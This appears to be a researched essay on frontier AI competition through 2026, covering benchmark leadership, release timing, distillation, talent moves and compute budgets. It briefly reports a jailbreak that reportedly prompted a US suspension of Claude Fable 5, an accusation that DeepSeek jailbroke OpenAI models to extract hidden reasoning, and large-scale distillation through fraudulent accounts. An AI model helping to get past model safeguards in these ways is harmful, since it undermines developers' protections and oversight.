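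There was no overall winner in the developers' own test results at the time, which Buntz collected. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, far ahead of Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1%. Opus 4.5 narrowly led on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, with 80.9% to GPT-5.2's 80.0%. Gemini 3 Pro beat both on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In Epoch AI's later scores, the standard GPT-5.2 was only 0.32 points above Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro was another point higher.

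The episode made it hard to keep treating Google as a follower. It also showed that a released lead can be much larger than the underlying one. OpenAI could answer Gemini 3 Pro within 23 days because it already had a competitive model in development. Training a frontier model from scratch takes longer than that. Google had a released lead in November, but its underlying lead over OpenAI was probably much smaller than three points, if it had one.

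### From four close rivals to two

The race was closest in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, and within two weeks xAI released Grok 4.20 and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four companies' best models were within 1.6 ECI points of each other, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

Four months later, only two companies seemed to be competing for the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic had the top nine models in Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tenth, by then 6.2 points behind the leader, or about five months of progress. Meta's Muse Spark, from April, was half a point behind Gemini. xAI's newer Grok 4.3 Beta scored five points less than Grok 4.20. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was eight points behind the leader.

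The scores were good evidence that Google's released models had fallen behind, but weaker evidence about what Google could build. Its newer models on the list, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, were from its Flash line of smaller models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Google was still improving even though it had not released a new large model that could compete for first place.

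### The 19 days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it immediately took first place on the Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put it about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. Anthropic also had the second-best model on the index, Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later, Anthropic switched off Fable 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive from the US government on 12 June. The directive cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.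 Its other models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the technique to find a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said these were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This account comes from the company under restriction, and the government had not published its evidence.

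The shutdown lasted 19 days. The US Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to the-geek.ru's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. Under the terms, which the Russian site attributes to Politico, Anthropic agreed to do more to detect risks, to cooperate with the government on new releases and to report malicious activity it found.

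No rival overtook Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index during the shutdown. Its removal still cut Anthropic's lead there to a single point, because Opus 4.8 was then its best available model. The company's underlying lead, if it had one, was the same on 13 June as on 11 June. Customers simply lost access to it. (thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote during the shutdown that three days had been long enough for many users to miss the model.)

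Fable 5 never led the ECI in the mid-2026 scores, but Epoch AI's later scores put it ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The later scores would give Anthropic a third period in first place, from 9 June until OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. For 19 days of that period, no customer could use Fable 5, so GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest ECI score of any available model under either set of scores.

The comeback was quick, and by 7 July Fable 5 was first on Arena's rankings for text, coding and agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. In the text ranking, Google's best model was seventh, OpenAI's was tenth and DeepSeek's was 38th.

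### Different leaders on different measures

In the second half of 2026, who was ahead depended heavily on the measure. In late July, for example, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 first on its Intelligence Index by one point, followed by Fable 5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first on the ECI, with Fable 5 next among the three at 161 and Opus 5 last at 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

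Both companies released a stronger model at the start of September. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a record score on the 1st, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Fable 5.1 can't have led the ECI for long, if it ever did, because Astra was ahead by 166 points to 164 by 16 September, as Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

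Lee also scored the models separately on mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Anthropic therefore still had the better model for many programmers, who are among the heaviest users of these systems. The two models tied on the Intelligence Index.

Google returned to the frontier with Gemini 4 Argon, which it gave to selected partners on 30 September and released to the public on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Argon an ECI score of 166, level with Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released only about a month earlier, scored 157. The nine-point difference equals more than seven months of frontier progress, so most of it must reflect the switch from a small model to a large one. Google had very likely been closer to the frontier all summer than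 its Flash models suggested.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI on 23 October with 169 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168. Astra had gained three points since September as Epoch AI updated its scores. Argon did not put Google first, but five models from three companies were within three points of each other, whereas only two companies had competed for the lead in the spring.

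Google reached first place on the Intelligence Index with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, but didn't stay there long. Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Carbon's general release on 10 November came a day after Fable 5.2's, so Artificial Analysis had presumably tested Carbon during an earlier limited release like Argon's. If so, Carbon led the index before most customers could use it.

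Even then, Fable 5.2 was ahead on some tests and behind on others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Carbon at 61.2%. Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%, and was also well ahead of it on Arena's text leaderboard.

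### Which developers have led, and whether tenures are still shortening

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI since March 2023. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.2 led in January 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 took over in February. Anthropic has been first for most of the time since late May, with Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The main exceptions were a tie with GPT-6 Astra in September and a short lead by Carbon. On Arena, Google led for much of 2025, Anthropic led in July 2026, and Google was ahead again by the autumn.

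xAI has also had brief turns in first place. Arena ranked Grok 3 first in February 2025, and Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first that July. On the ECI, Grok 4 scored exactly the same as OpenAI's o3, to two decimal places, but OpenAI had released o3-pro a month earlier and was 0.94 points ahead. If o3-pro had come out a little later, xAI might have a share of first place in the ECI record as well.

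Two other companies have come close on the ECI without leading it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it came out in July 2024, and Mistral's Large 2, released a day later, was 2.5 points behind. Among the Chinese models in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, DeepSeek-R1 was the closest to the leader on its release date, at 3.03 points behind o1 in January 2025. On the Intelligence Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four points behind the leader in late July 2026.

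Tenures in first place became much shorter after GPT-4, but there is little sign that they are still shortening. The next three leaders lasted 40, 34 and 38 days, less than most leaders since. Models that took first place on the ECI in 2024 kept it for a median of 62 days, compared with 55 days for those that took it in 2025. The groups contain only six and seven models, so a one-week difference is very weak evidence of a trend.

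The figures for 2026 are less certain, but they don't suggest a further fall. GPT-5.3 Codex led for only 28 days and GPT-5.4 Pro for 49. On the mid-2026 scores, GPT-5.5 Pro then led for at least 76 days, the longest run since o1, until GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. On the later scores, Fable 5 ended that run after 47 days. GPT-5.6 Sol led for seven or eight weeks. GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on 23 October, 50 days after its release.

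There is even less evidence that developers' spells in the lead are getting shorter. OpenAI's three completed spells after GPT-4 lasted 72, 194 and then 216 days. The spell that began with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 had reached 187 days by mid-June 2026, and it continued through the summer according to the scores as they stood then. Anthropic's and Google's spells in the same data lasted between 22 and 84 days. The refitted scores weaken this pattern, because they break OpenAI's latest spell in June, and by October OpenAI was sharing first place with Anthropic.

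## Why do rivals catch up and overtake?

Rivals overtake each other partly because companies release their models on different dates. First place among released models can pass back and forth even if one developer is ahead in development the whole time.

### How release dates move the lead

Suppose developers A and B both improve by 1.25 points a month, which is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures at the frontier. B is always one month behind A. Each releases its best model every four months, and B releases two months after A.

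| Month | A can build | B can build | New release | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.25 | A's model, scoring 0 | A |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | B's model, scoring 1.25 | B |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 | A's model, scoring 5 | A |
| 6 | 7.5 | 6.25 | B's model, scoring 6.25 | B |
| 8 | 10 | 8.75 | A's model, scoring 10 | A |
| 10 | 12.5 | 11.25 | B's model, scoring 11.25 | B |

A can build a better model than B throughout this period, but the two developers alternate every two months in having the best released model. B takes the lead when its new model comes out because A's latest release was finished two months earlier.

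B can lead only if its lag behind A is shorter than the time between A's release and its own. With releases two months apart, B never leads if it is more than two months behind. The release dates also affect how long B leads. If B released six weeks after A instead of two months, it would lead for two and a half months out of every four, despite being the weaker developer.

Frequent changes of leader are therefore weak evidence of parity. They show that the follower's lag is shorter than the time between the leader's releases, but there can still be a lasting gap. The margins are better evidence of the gap. Each new model from A beats B's latest by 3.75 points, while each new model from B beats A's latest by only 1.25.

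Timing probably also flattered Google when Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025. A straight line between OpenAI's leading models of 7 October and 11 December puts OpenAI at 153.22 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that day, against Gemini's 153.43. By this estimate Google's underlying lead was only 0.2 points. (Progress inside a company is not really a straight line, and OpenAI was hurrying.)

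Companies can overtake each other repeatedly over several years only if something keeps their rates of progress close together. If A improved just 10% faster than B in the example, B would take first place for the last time in month 10. Timing cannot explain why the lag stays short enough for the lead to keep changing. One possible explanation is that the companies learn from each other.

### What rivals learn from each other

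Some of the most important methods are public. In 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Google paid for the research, and OpenAI used it to build its best-known product, ChatGPT. The T stands for Transformer, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out.

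Followers publish useful methods too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes three techniques in DeepSeek's V3, which used a tenth of the training compute of the next best open model, Llama 3. Multi-head latent attention compresses the information about earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory. DeepSeek also improved the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. But the leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers, and if every company becomes three times as efficient, one with ten times its rivals' compute keeps that advantage.

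Developers have become more secretive. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The frontier usually advances about seven ECI points in six months, which is more than any new leader since GPT-4 has gained over the previous one. A paper published that late can help a developer that is far behind, but it is unlikely to decide who leads next.

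Releasing a model can show rivals that a method works, even if the developer keeps the method secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and did not show users their full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has done something, others know it is possible and put serious effort into it. They can also avoid some of the dead ends, which could save a lot of compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI.

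R1 probably took much less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative. R1 matched o1 on some well-known tests but was three ECI points behind it, or between two and three months of progress. R1 is also an uncertain example of learning from a rival's success, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking its models to get at their hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

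In a clearer case from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team was working from limited public information.

### Staff who change employers

Researchers who leave for rivals take their experience with them. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini and co-author of the Transformer paper, to OpenAI. At almost the same time it lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Nolan reports, using figures from the data company Zeki, that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the preceding year joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI.

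Courts have done little to stop developers from hiring away rivals' staff. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal trade secrets. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend it again. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

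It is less clear that staff moves help followers. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse, according to a report by the investment firm SignalFire covered by Fortune (2025). Anthropic was a follower on the ECI when the report came out, so these moves may have helped it catch up. But people also leave small laboratories for the leaders. By August 2026 Thinking Machines had lost four of its co-founders within a year, and the latest to leave was reportedly returning to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

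Broader data show a similar mixture. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers received 56% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Yet the firms at the centre of the network of AI workers' moves changed often. In the United States, 73% of these firms kept their central position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other jobs. Leading employers in the data include Walmart and General Motors, so the study is only loosely relevant to the few companies at the frontier.

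Staff moves explain even less of how Chinese developers caught up. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not compete with the American laboratories for the same pool of talent (Fortune, 2026), so they must have caught up mainly in other ways.

### Distillation

Strictly speaking, distillation means training one model to reproduce the probabilities that another gives to each possible next token. Rivals can't do this with most commercial models because the sellers don't reveal enough of those probabilities. Instead, rivals collect the models' answers and train their own models on them.

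In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the three companies, including more than 13 million to MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

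The reported volumes have since grown. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek's total in the February report was about 150,000. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce has called similar claims by the American government groundless.

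People who accept that the Chinese companies distilled American models disagree about how much it helped. Anthropic claims that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. According to CyberScoop, three US security agencies went further in September 2026, calling distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts in his newsletter, Interconnects, that distillation is a crucial factor. None of the published figures measure how much distillation improved any of these models.

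The amount of data is large enough to matter. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had about 20 billion. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Experiments with open models show what a student can learn from a teacher. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares the results:

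| Model | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Math scores held up well even in tiny models, but science scores fell quickly as models got smaller. A follower can therefore seem to have caught up if you look only at the skills it copied. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

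Reinforcement learning limits what a follower can copy, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, not Claude's. The follower still has to pay for the computing that generates those attempts and build the tasks and graders. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, and so has both direct knowledge of the practice and a reason to play it down.

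A developer can train a model on an older model's answers, add its own training and sometimes surpass the older model, but by then the older model's maker already has a better one. On the benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July 2026, K3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported early results suggesting that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. This may provide a better test of whether distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. If it is, their lag should grow over the next few generations of models, unless they find other models to distill.

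Distillation cannot explain much of the turnover in first place so far, because the companies in these accusations are Chinese and no Chinese developer has led the ECI. American companies can also copy from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

### Is there a "secret sauce"?

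A leader could stay ahead by keeping its methods secret if they were the main source of better models, but if the main source is compute, any company that buys enough of it can catch up. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of secret methods and compute using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

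They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with the compute used in training. Their regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, has this form:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The left side, the log-odds, counts a gain from 89% to 99% as larger than one from 50% to 60%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and date would predict. The remainder covers everything specific to one model.

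The estimate for β is 0.79. A model that scores 50% should therefore score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other effect by β shows how much compute it is worth. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so better shared methods were worth a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, compared with the earliest period. (Oddly, all of this gain appears by the middle period, with none afterwards, so it would be unwise to read a steady rate into it.)

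The study uses a Shapley decomposition to divide the credit among factors. The factors overlap because some developers have more compute than others, so the credit each factor gets depends on which one you consider first. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, developer alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 50%. Starting with compute gives it 40 points and leaves 10 for developer, while starting with developer gives each factor 25. The Shapley method averages over every possible order (there are six with three factors), so in this example compute gets 32.5 points and developer gets 17.5.

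Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain 14% to 18%, depending on whether the sample includes all developers or just the major ones. Almost half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to perform as well as one at the 90th percentile.

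The study's best-known figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and calculated how much each part of the regression contributed to their scores. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Between the two models, the score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. In the regression, that much extra compute is enough to account for the whole improvement.

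This is good evidence about why the best models of 2025 were better than those of 2023, but much weaker evidence about why one leading company is ahead of another at a given moment. The difference in compute between rivals at the frontier is never close to 5,000-fold. If two companies have about the same amount, compute can't explain the difference between their models.

The study also cannot reliably rank the leaders' methods. Its central estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as compute-efficient as a small developer, but the margin of error is so wide that the true ratio could be below one or in the hundreds. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain.

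Companies seldom disclose the compute behind closed models, so the figures for 16 models are outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. When the analysis was repeated without these models, compute remained the largest contributor to progress at the frontier, but the top model was DeepSeek V3 instead of GPT-4.5.

A bigger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on the compute they use when answering. As a result, its frontier includes GPT-4.5, which never actually led the ECI because o1 was already ahead when GPT-4.5 came out. The study reports that frontier progress appears less dependent on compute when ten reasoning models are included, though compute still matters most. The data end in March 2025. Reinforcement learning has become much more important since then, and nobody has repeated the analysis on a comparable set of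 newer models.

### The case that know-how is hard to copy

Followers seem unable to get everything they need by copying leaders. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could take the leaders' methods from papers, former employees and model outputs. Even when a follower copies a method perfectly, it still has to train a model with it while the leader moves on.

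Large amounts of compute do not guarantee a good model either. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. The "secret sauce" study also supports this when limited to its 61 large models from major developers, where OpenAI's developer effect is equivalent to about four times Google's compute and 30 times Meta's. I would not put much weight on the exact ratios because they depend on compute estimates, but they suggest that methods still matter among leading developers.

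Companies also pay large sums for researchers, which suggests that they value know-how. Google spent more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.AI, according to Axios. But high pay does not prove that secrets last, because a researcher who can find the next improvement is worth a great deal even if rivals copy the last one within months.

Compute and know-how are hard to separate because developers use compute to find better methods. The study counts only the compute used to train a model, so gains from a large compute budget for experiments can show up as a developer effect. Some methods also help more at larger scale. The study tested whether the benefit of compute had grown over time, and the estimates pointed that way but were too imprecise to confirm it.

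On balance, the evidence suggests that compute explains who stays near the frontier, and that know-how explains much of who is first among companies with similar resources. The advantage from know-how seems to be temporary. Reasoning models produced the two largest jumps in the ECI record, but a competitor with much less compute had a comparable model within about four months.

A rough calculation suggests how much copying might help a company with less compute. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year (the rate Epoch AI gives), then effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would be about 11 months behind. Kimi K3 was only five or six months behind on the ECI, which corresponds to a threefold gap in effective compute.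 If Moonshot had a tenth of the leaders' compute, it must have made up the remaining factor of about three through distillation, unusually efficient methods or training aimed at the benchmarks.

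## What does a developer need in order to lead, and how many have it?

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. All three have vast computing power, large research staffs and the money to keep expanding. These resources are probably necessary to lead. Moonshot came within about five months of the American leaders with much less computing power, but did not pass them. The resources are clearly not sufficient, because Meta and xAI have most of them too and have never led the ECI.

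### Computing power

Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
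|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the two companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta owned 2.3 million, more than OpenAI rented, and needs many of them to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies.

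Epoch AI thinks these are probably the five developers with the most computing power, though it knows little about Amazon's and Microsoft's own efforts to build models. The figures are also a year old. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling, so the gap between them has probably narrowed.

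### The final training run is a small part of the cost

GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to a speculative estimate from Epoch AI. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, which is fairly typical for training, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. By the end of that year, half its capacity was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train GPT-5 in just over two days, though a real training run uses fewer chips for longer. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $115 million, less than 1% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

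Much of the rest pays for experiments. A developer tests changes to a model's design, data and training at small scale, repeats the promising ones at larger scale and drops most of them. It needs these results to know which final run is worth doing. A company that could afford the run but not the experiments would have to copy other companies' choices or guess.

Post-training has also become expensive. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. A cost estimate that covers only pre-training therefore misses much more than it did two years ago.

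Serving customers takes a large share too, and a developer can't avoid it if it wants the released lead.

Smaller developers also spend most of their budgets on computing. Even when a model's final training run is cheap, the research behind it can be very expensive. Z.ai spent 58% of its budget on computing for research and training in the first half of 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which repeats Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion budget on computing in 2025.

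### Money to keep buying it

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's filing for its share offering (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic spent well over half of that on computing. The filing also shows about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly seven times its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within 12 months.

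A company can promise this much because other people lend the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the interest and the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors get 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't protect, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

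Investors were therefore willing to take some risk on Anthropic directly if they were paid for it. They committed much of this money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

That is plausible for companies that are growing as fast as Anthropic or have a rich parent. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Google and Meta can pay for their laboratories out of their other businesses, and xAI has the backing of SpaceX. Chinese start-ups have much less to offer a lender. If China's six leading AI firms together earn a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, they take in about $10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic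 spends on computing in a quarter.

Even a company with enough money has to wait for chips. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the big data-centre companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, yet the industry was still not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customers wanted more than it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A newcomer that raised $50 billion today would probably struggle to have a competitive fleet of chips before 2028.

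### Researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff in 2025, though far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of that year, yet DeepSeek was within months of the frontier. A small team can evidently follow closely, but nobody has yet shown that one can lead.

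Computing power also helps a developer recruit. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories struggle to attract researchers from the United States partly because chip shortages leave them less freedom to experiment. Lower pay is another reason, since Chinese laboratories offer roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

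Headcount may be becoming a weaker guide to which developers can lead. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. If agents run more of the experiments, a company with plenty of chips could partly make up for a smaller staff, but it would be much harder to make up for a shortage of chips with more staff.

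### Four companies that test the requirements

xAI shows how little a huge training run can achieve without good methods. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scores 2.6 points higher on the ECI. The comparison between Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1 is even less flattering: R1 scores slightly higher with almost 90 times less training compute, though it had the advantage of being a reasoning model.

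But xAI had the least computing power of the five companies in the table. If a company with less computing power puts much of it into one very large training run, it has less left for experiments and may choose its methods badly as a result. So xAI's problem could still have been too little compute for experiments.

That explanation became harder to believe in 2026, when xAI began renting capacity to its rivals. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A company that thought it lacked only chips would be unlikely to rent out so many, although SpaceX could use the income and was expanding Colossus 2.

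xAI's models were not always far behind. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 came almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, and Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". By the time Grok 4.7 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models than the ones it was meant to beat. xAI can build a competitive model, but so far it has been too slow or too inefficient to build the best one.

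When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had more chips than OpenAI and plenty of money, but the model scored about 12 ECI points below the leader. Meta seems to have lacked the right team. It then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, and offered top researchers very large pay packages. A year after Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark model scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time, according to Epoch AI. Meta's lag had shrunk from about ten months to about two.

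The new staff may not deserve all the credit, because Meta probably gave frontier AI a larger share of its chips at the same time. Muse Wonder then reached third place on Arena in mid-November 2026, though Arena measures which answers people like. In August, a Meta employee had told Axios that the company still felt behind the frontier laboratories. Meta's experience suggests that a rich company can buy its way back to the frontier in about a year, although Meta has not yet reached first place.

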